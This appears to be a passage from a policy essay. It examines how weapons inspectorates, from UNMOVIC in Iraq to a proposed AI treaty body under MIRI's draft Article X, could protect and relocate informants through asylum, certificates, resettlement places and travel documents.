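By March, Iraq had begun to name people who it said had helped destroy its chemical and biological weapons in 1991. These witnesses mattered most because Iraq said it had no documents to prove the destruction. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* notes that the inspectors left before they could interview some who had destroyed anthrax.

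That June, Blix told the Council that more of these interviews might have helped, but that the regime made the credibility of all of them doubtful (United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003)). He was a little more hopeful in his 2004 book. In a passage quoted in American Diplomacy's review of the book, *Disarming Iraq* (2004), he wrote that continued inspections with guaranteed large-scale interviews of technical staff could conceivably have shown that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. He meant interviews inside Iraq. He also admitted that it would have been difficult to persuade the inspectors and the world, let alone the United States.

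A scientist taken abroad would still have found it hard to persuade people. Kamel had told the inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, but this did not settle the matter. Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer whom intelligence officers called "Curveball", found a more receptive audience when he sought asylum in Germany and claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States used his account to argue for war, and in 2011 he admitted that he had made it up.

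Promising informants residence lets honest people speak safely, but it also gives dishonest people a reason to say what their hosts hope to hear. An organization can reduce this danger by basing protection on the risk a person faces rather than on how dramatic their information is, though it still has to check the information.

### The American visas

The United States pressed hardest for scientists to leave Iraq, and it could also have offered them a home. A bill from Senators Joseph Biden and Arlen Specter would have offered safe haven to up to 500 Iraqi weapons scientists and their families in return for information. The Senate approved it by voice vote in November 2002, just before adjourning for the year (Fox News' *Bill gives Iraq scientists safe haven*). The House of Representatives did not pass it, so it lapsed.

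Senators brought it back as the Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003. It would have let the Attorney General, in coordination with the Secretary of State and the head of the CIA, admit scientists, engineers and technicians from the weapons programmes for permanent residence. Agres (2003), in *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists*, reports that the Senate passed it unanimously on 20 March 2003. That was two days after the inspectors left and a day after the war began. The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee on 24 March, according to the U.S. Congress' *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003), and it never became law.

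American officials could already admit a few people under section 7 of the CIA Act of 1949. It allows the head of the CIA, the Attorney General and the immigration commissioner, acting together, to admit a foreigner for permanent residence if this serves national security or the intelligence mission. The usual grounds for refusing entry do not apply, so a person can be admitted without a passport. The limit is 100 people a year, including close relatives. If all 54 people on UNMOVIC's list had each brought a spouse and three children, they would have filled nearly three years' places.

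The other model was the U.S. Congress' *Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992*. It offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union, not counting spouses and children. The law treated these scientists as people of "exceptional ability" and, according to AILA's *Sunset of Soviet Scientist Classification* (1996), did not require them to have a job offer. It expired in 1996, and Congress revived it in September 2002 with a limit of 950. Its purpose was to keep weapons experts from selling their skills to other governments, so they did not have to inform on anyone. In one respect, this makes it a better model for informants, because a government can admit a whole class of people with certain skills without marking each of them as a traitor at home.

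With the 2003 bill in force, Blix could have told a scientist about the 500 places but not promised him one, because American officials would have decided who got them. As Agres describes it, the bill rewarded sharing information with the US government, so a scientist who trusted only the UN might have had to talk to the CIA as well. Biden's 2002 version was better on this point because it also counted information given to the UN or the IAEA.

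An inspectorate could avoid some of these problems by agreeing on relocation with several governments before it invites anyone to travel. It would also help to exclude any government that is preparing to invade the informant's country.

### What inspectors can do for informants today

Neither the IAEA nor the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a general power like the one in paragraph 5. The Council created that power only for Iraq and would need a new resolution to create it for another country.

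The IAEA's Statute provides for access to people whose jobs involve nuclear material under its safeguards. But the standard agreements that states sign with the agency mainly cover material, records and places, and do not provide for taking anyone abroad. For years the IAEA asked to interview Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a physicist it linked to Iran's past weapons work. Iran never made him available, and he died in an ambush near Tehran in 2020.

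The Chemical Weapons Convention is clearer but less helpful to an informant. Inspectors may interview staff at a facility only "in the presence of representatives of the inspected State Party", who may object to questions they consider irrelevant. Resolution 1441, by contrast, let Blix interview Iraqis without government minders present.

The OPCW has wider rights when it investigates an alleged chemical attack, and can then interview victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff. For attacks in Syria, its investigators met some witnesses in other countries, with help from private groups. The convention does not let the OPCW give witnesses a visa or a home, so their permission to stay after the interview depended only on the country they were in.

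## What could an AI inspectorate issue or promise to a reporter?

As of early December 2026, no international body has the power to inspect AI projects. An engineer who knows of a dangerous project can tell a government or a journalist, but no AI treaty promises the engineer protection. There are only drafts, and the fullest would give people who report such projects asylum and travel papers without specifying which state must provide them.

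### Which AI bodies exist?

The closest body in name is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its seat in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that China became the first to ratify it in November. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that WAICO had 38 founding members by then, was still preparing to become fully operational, and would concentrate on partnerships and on building capacity in poorer countries.

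Xinhua lists making AI "beneficial, safe and fair" among WAICO's aims. The International Court of Justice found that the World Health Organization's health remit did not cover the legality of nuclear weapons, so a general aim of safe AI would be a weak basis for inspections and a weaker one for issuing travel documents. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, proposes giving WAICO authority to monitor compliance.

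The United States and China are still at the talking stage. In September 2026 they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

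Executives of American companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House on 29 September. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that these commitments give no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. A network of national AI institutes works on shared methods of testing models. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* proposes that an international agency permanently host this network. The agency would support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, but would not license every model.

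### What Article X offers a reporter

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). An early version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters say they are not well versed in international law and present it as an illustration.

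The draft would ban the largest training runs, the computations that produce new AI models, and create an International Superintelligence Agency to check compliance. Article X covers people who in good faith give the agency or a party credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. They include employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers. The article also covers relatives and close associates who help them or are in danger because of the report.

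Parties must prevent retaliation against reporters, including criminal charges, visa cancellation and restriction of movement. Confidentiality agreements do not bar anyone from reporting. The agency runs secure channels, which reporters can use anonymously, and may disclose a reporter's identity only when strictly necessary. Under the last clause, the parties "shall offer asylum or humanitarian protection" to reporters and their families, supply "safe-conduct travel documents" and coordinate secure transit.

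That is more than any existing arms control treaty gives an informant, and the drafters divided the duties correctly, with the agency receiving the report and states providing documents and residence. But a duty that falls on all parties is easy to evade, because each can wait for another to act. Read literally, the clause also obliges the accused state to offer asylum to its own engineer who reported it.

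It also leaves out most of what made such papers work in the past. It does not define a safe-conduct document, require other parties to accept one, or provide for anyone to take the holder back. Nobody is assigned to decide whether a person reported in good faith, so a consul who doubts the story can refuse a visa and claim to be following the treaty.

The number of people who qualify could also grow quickly, because the definition appears to count an endangered colleague as a reporter, and that colleague's family would then qualify too. Hans Blix's inspectors faced a milder form of this problem in Iraq, because resolution 1441 mentioned only family members, but they never solved it.

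Another article would work against Article X. To verify the ban on certain research, the agency could monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who used to do that research, and it would report what it learned to its council. A relocated engineer might well be one of the people monitored. The treaty should exempt protected people from this monitoring, or at least keep their addresses out of the reports.

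### The November 2025 version

Two months after the book came out, MIRI's governance team published a fuller text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the clauses on reporters almost word for word, but the parties now "offer" asylum where the website draft had "shall offer". The drafters still describe this as a provision for asylum, so they probably meant no change, but a government that wanted to avoid offering asylum could argue that the new wording does not require it.

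The two drafts place those clauses in very different institutions. The website draft has a council of 15 states that decides most matters by majority. The November version begins with a council of only the United States and China, which must agree on everything and can each veto the decisions of a technical body beneath them. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement would work without both countries, and that each will want to rely on its own intelligence services. Both points seem right, but two of the resulting rules are bad for reporters.

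The technical body must pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments, and it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. The text makes no exception for a reporter's name, although Article X elsewhere restricts its disclosure. A researcher's home state may also oversee interviews with the researcher "to ensure no misconduct", much as Iraqi officials sat in on many of the UN weapons inspectors' interviews with Iraqi scientists. The website draft has no such provision.

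The drafters say in their commentary that they added the clauses on reporters because nothing in the nuclear treaties protects an informant whose own government retaliates. They also question whether reporters would qualify for asylum, because the 1951 Refugee Convention covers persecution only for certain reasons. An amendment or an extra agreement may be necessary to make reporting on AI one of them.

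Some reporters may not qualify as refugees, but others could argue that exposing their government's breach of a treaty expressed a political opinion, or that the government would treat it as one. The parties could also agree among themselves to accept this argument, which would be much easier than amending a convention that binds many states outside the AI treaty. Article X already offers "humanitarian protection" as an alternative, so a government can let a reporter stay without deciding whether they are a refugee. However, someone with this weaker status has no right to a travel document under the Refugee Convention, so the AI treaty would have to provide that right in clearer words than "safe-conduct".

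### Later versions and other proposals

On 15 July 2026 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a shorter version under the same title in the proceedings of a conference on safe AI. It mentions whistleblowers only in passing, as one way to find hidden chips or forbidden research. It does not mention asylum or travel papers, and it refers readers to the appendices of the earlier paper for the treaty text. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement's fifteen articles says Article X provides protections and confidential channels.

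So the drafters have not withdrawn the offer of asylum, but a minister who reads only the short versions would not know that signing means taking people in. That is awkward because asylum is among the commitments an interior ministry is most likely to resist.

The research institute LawAI has published *Radical Optionality*, an essay by its director, Christoph Winter, and a colleague, Charlie Bullock. The essay recommends that employees of AI companies be able to report dangers to suitable government offices without fear of retaliation. This protection would help an engineer whose employer is hiding something from the government, but it would do little for one whose government is hiding something from other countries.

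### Four things a treaty could provide

A treaty could go further than Article X in at least four ways, and they can be combined.

| Design | What the treaty would have to provide | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of protected status | The inspectorate's head certifies that someone needs protection. Parties accept this unless they can disprove it, admit the holder for a fixed period, and do not send them to the accused state. | All parties |
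| The inspectorate's own travel document | An express power to issue it, a duty to accept it, and a list of states that will readmit any holder while it is valid. | All parties for acceptance; only the listed states for readmission |
| Standing resettlement places | A yearly number of places, families included, with a deadline for the visa and permanent residence papers before anyone travels. | Only the states that pledge places |
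| Appointment to the staff | Privileges and immunities for officials, including exemption from immigration rules, and an agreement with the UN on laissez-passers. | The host state and other states that accept the privileges |

A certificate would be the easiest to set up. It resembles the papers an international authority can already supply under Article 25 of the Refugee Convention. It would also spare the reporter from persuading each new official from scratch.

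If the treaty requires each party to admit the holder only for a fixed period, such as ninety days, each can suggest another country when the period ends. Airline staff will not have seen the certificate before and may refuse to let the holder board. The accused state will also say that the inspectorate has certified a criminal. If the treaty lets any party reject a certificate because the holder is an alleged criminal, the home government can make the certificate useless by bringing charges.

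The inspectorate could issue reporters its own travel document, as the UN did for Namibian students, whose papers carried Zambia's promise to take them back. The promise has to last as long as the document is valid. Otherwise a listed state could withdraw its promise while the holder was abroad, leaving them with a valid document and nowhere to return to.

The booklet would probably add little for most reporters. A state that is willing to readmit every holder could give them its own passport for foreigners, as Poland did for Belarusians. Border officers already know such passports, a friendly government could issue one the same week, and the inspectorate would avoid the cost of producing its own. An inspectorate's booklet might still help someone in a country where none of the listed states has a consulate.

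Resettlement places give reporters a home, which the other designs do not. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that the people critical to the most advanced work probably number in the hundreds. If one in a hundred of the 5,000 made a report that forced them to leave, and each took a partner and two children, an inspectorate would need 200 places. A dozen states could provide these over several years. Chip factories employ far more people, about a million by the same estimate, but few of them would know of a hidden training run.

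A receiving state can break its pledge, as Niger did with the eight Rwandans. A state that pledges places will also want to refuse some people, and it may find a reason to refuse those with powerful enemies. The treaty could allow refusal only for a serious crime or a real security risk, and require an answer within, say, two days so that the inspectorate can ask another state.

A party can leave MIRI's agreement on 12 months' notice, and nothing in the asylum clause protects people who have already moved if that happens. Their residence should therefore be based on the receiving state's own law, so that it continues if that state leaves the agreement or the inspectorate closes.

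Appointment to the staff would suit an engineer whom the inspectors really need for months of work. It would not protect most others, because they made their disclosure before the appointment. Dumitru Mazilu's UN role also did not get him out of Romania. Judging by MIRI's summary, none of the fifteen articles in its draft agreement deals with privileges and immunities, so even the inspectors would need a further agreement.

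### An engineer in state A

Suppose states A, B and D have joined a treaty like the website draft, with certificates and resettlement places added. The inspectorate has its seat in B, and D has pledged places. C has not joined, and the usual flights from A to D stop in C. An engineer in A learns of a training run far above the limit, in a data centre that A has never declared.

The engineer first writes anonymously through the secure channel. The inspectors compare the account with A's register of large chip clusters, which each party must update at least every 90 days. If the account looks credible, they ask who the engineer is, because they cannot get D to issue a visa to an anonymous person.

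The inspectors then have to decide how long to wait before the inspectorate calls a surprise inspection. Once it does, A has 24 hours to open the site and will know that somebody has talked. Under the draft, officials may also search people leaving the site. The engineer should therefore be out of the country first. But every day of delay lets the run continue or gives A time to hide it. A few days' delay seems defensible, though a month does not. The inspectors should tell the engineer the limit before asking for a name.

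**Leaving A.** A has promised not to restrict a reporter's movement, but the engineer can invoke that promise only by telling A that they are a reporter, which they will not want to do at passport control. They will probably do better to leave as an ordinary traveller on their own passport, with their family if that will not arouse suspicion. If A keeps its senior researchers' passports, or makes them ask permission to travel, none of the four designs gets the engineer across the border.

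To get the engineer a visa for D, the inspectorate's head sends D a certificate, and D has two days to answer. D should issue the visa electronically if it can, because A may watch who visits D's consulate. D also prepares the residence papers now, while the engineer can still decide not to go.

**Changing planes in C.** As long as the passport is valid and D has issued a visa, C has little reason to question the engineer. If A cancels the passport during the flight, the engineer is in serious trouble, because A may ask C to detain them for stealing state secrets and C has no obligations to the inspectorate. The certificate might persuade an official in C to help, but the official would not have to. A consul from D could do more by bringing an emergency travel document to the airport, along with D's written promise to admit the family. It would be better to avoid C by taking a longer route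 through B, which would keep the engineer in countries that have promised not to send them back.

**Living in D.** The family arrives with permission to stay, work and attend school. D also gives them a travel document, since A will not renew their passports. If the inspectors want to question the engineer at their headquarters in B, B has to admit the engineer as an invited visitor under a typical headquarters agreement, and D has to let the engineer return. The inspectors could fly to D instead, which would be simpler and would keep the engineer's name out of B's files.

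The reporter in this case depends mainly on D's pledge. The certificate makes D act quickly, and the inspectorate's own travel document would matter only at the airport in C, where officials would be least likely to accept it.

### If the host is the accused state

If the hidden training run is in B and the engineer lives near the inspectorate, they could walk in with the evidence, and B's police could not follow them inside. This may be the worst case, even though it sounds like the safest.

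The building is in B, so the engineer has to cross B's territory to reach the airport. B's prosecutors can charge the engineer with leaking secrets. If the headquarters agreement follows the ones in New York and Vienna, the inspectorate has promised not to shelter people avoiding arrest. If it lets the engineer stay anyway, they could spend years there, as Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre did in Colombia's embassy in Lima. B can also watch who enters the building, and many of the inspectorate's clerks and technicians will be B's citizens.

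Before choosing a seat, an inspectorate could plan to keep the servers for its reporting channel in a country outside the host state and open a second office there, with its own headquarters agreement and authority to issue certificates. Engineers in the host state would then have no reason to go near the main building.

The headquarters agreement could also require the host to let any certified person leave within 48 hours, accompanied to the airport by diplomats from another party. B might refuse, but that would visibly break a simple promise, and other parties could react without first settling whether the hidden training run exists.

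The host is likely to be a major AI country, because such countries have the money and want the influence. WAICO's seat is in China. If its members ever gave it inspectors, an engineer in Shanghai would be in this position, as would an engineer in New York if the UN ran the inspectorate from there.

### If the United States and China run the council

Under the November 2025 version, the reporting channel itself could expose an engineer in either country. The technical body must give both governments everything it receives, so if a Chinese engineer writes to it, Beijing may learn the engineer's name at the same time as Washington. An American engineer would face the same risk from Washington. Another rule prohibits unnecessary disclosure of a reporter's identity, but the draft does not settle which rule prevails, and the duty to withhold nothing is the more specific of the two.

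The accused government would have other ways to stop the case. Both council members must agree to a surprise inspection. Apparently they must also agree to any finding that one of them has punished a reporter, because the council decides by consensus. The council also adopts the budget, so either government could refuse money for resettlement. Under the website draft, China and the United States would have permanent seats. If accused, either could read the file, but the other members could outvote it.

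The engineer would still have one strong protector, the rival power. Article X covers reports to any party as well as to the coalition, so a Chinese engineer could report directly to the United States, which already has laws for admitting useful foreigners. The engineer would probably get a visa faster than any inspectorate could arrange one, but would also look like a spy, and other countries would receive the evidence as an American accusation.

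This protection depends on the rival government's interest in the evidence. It works well for the engineer with proof of a secret Chinese training run, but badly for one whose evidence the rival already has or both governments would prefer to ignore. An engineer in a smaller country may do better than either, since the two powers could agree to act and would have little to fear from the accused government.

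A third country, D, could take the engineer instead, but it would have to withstand pressure from one of the world's two largest economies for as long as the engineer lived there. Some governments would do this, particularly if several took reporters, so that none faced the pressure alone. D should know which government it will offend before it agrees, and the engineer should know how D has responded to such pressure in the past.

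The most useful amendment would have the technical body pass the evidence to both governments but withhold the reporter's name. Its director-general alone would decide on protection, and neither council member could veto that decision. The protection would be funded with money the parties had paid in advance.

Washington and Beijing may well refuse. They insist on seeing everything because neither trusts the technical body to choose what they see, and a report is hard to judge without knowing its source, as Curveball's fabricated claims about Iraq showed. One compromise would let a few reviewers whom both governments accept question the reporter, provided they keep the reporter's name secret. The two governments distrust each other, so it would be difficult for them to trust the same few people, but they would have to do roughly the same for the inspectors anyway.

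### A paper that gives its holder away

A special document for reporters would identify its holder as a reporter to every border officer who checked it. An officer in a country friendly to A could alert A with a telephone call, and so could a hotel clerk who photocopied the document.

Any special paper that a reporter has to carry and show could make them stand out, which is a serious objection to issuing one. The inspectorate could give the same booklet to its staff and visitors, but a family with small children would be unlikely to pass for a team of inspectors. It would be better for reporters to carry no special document. D can issue them the passport it gives to other foreigners, and the certificate can stay in a secure register, where a few named officials in each party can check it by a code.

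D's choice of residence permit matters for the same reason. If only AI reporters hold a certain permit, any bank that sees it will know the holder is one. D could instead admit them through its ordinary programme for skilled workers, where another software engineer would attract no attention. D would then pledge places in that programme and promise to decide applications quickly.

None of this hides the engineer from A for long. If thirty people knew about the training run and one of them has vanished, A can identify the engineer without seeing a passport. An inconspicuous document protects the engineer mainly during the journey and in the first weeks. After that, the engineer depends on D's willingness to let them stay.

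### Paying people to defect

Scher and colleagues suggest that states could pay reporters, but warn that governments may see this as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". The same worry applies to offers of residence. For an engineer in a poor or repressive country, residence in a rich one for the whole family may be worth more than any cash reward. A government might refuse to sign a treaty that offered this to its best researchers, or might sign and then stop them from travelling.

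Some of the drafters' choices support the suspicion, and Chinese or Russian negotiators would examine them closely. Article X promises reporters "incentives" as well as protection. The commentary cites as precedents for asylum the American laws that let the CIA bring in defectors and let the government recruit Soviet weapons scientists. It also cites the American programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as an example of controlling researchers by paying them well.

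One reply is that the arrangement is mutual. Each party accepts that its own engineers may report it, and in return gets a chance to learn that a rival is cheating. This should appeal to a government that intends to comply and fears that others won't. It is less persuasive to a government with many secrets, because an engineer who reports a forbidden training run may also take away secrets about lawful military work.

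The treaty can reduce that risk. It can protect only disclosures of violations, bar the inspectors from asking about other matters, and forbid D's intelligence service from requiring the engineer to answer questions in exchange for a visa. The last rule would be hard to enforce, and no such clause would have convinced the Iraqi government in 2003 that scientists who left would not talk to the CIA.

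The rules could also make protection less like a purchase. The inspectorate would pay no reward and never approach an engineer with an offer of residence. It would allocate places by the danger each person faced, so a driver in great danger would come before a famous scientist in little danger. Reporters would lose almost nothing if the word "incentives" were deleted from Article X.

If D has an AI industry, A will suspect it of taking the engineer in for their skills, and may sometimes be right. Countries with no advanced AI projects would make better hosts. If no such host is available, D could agree to keep the engineer out of advanced AI work for some years and pay them a decent living during that time. This restriction would be hard on someone who has already lost a career by telling the truth, and it would lead some engineers to stay silent.
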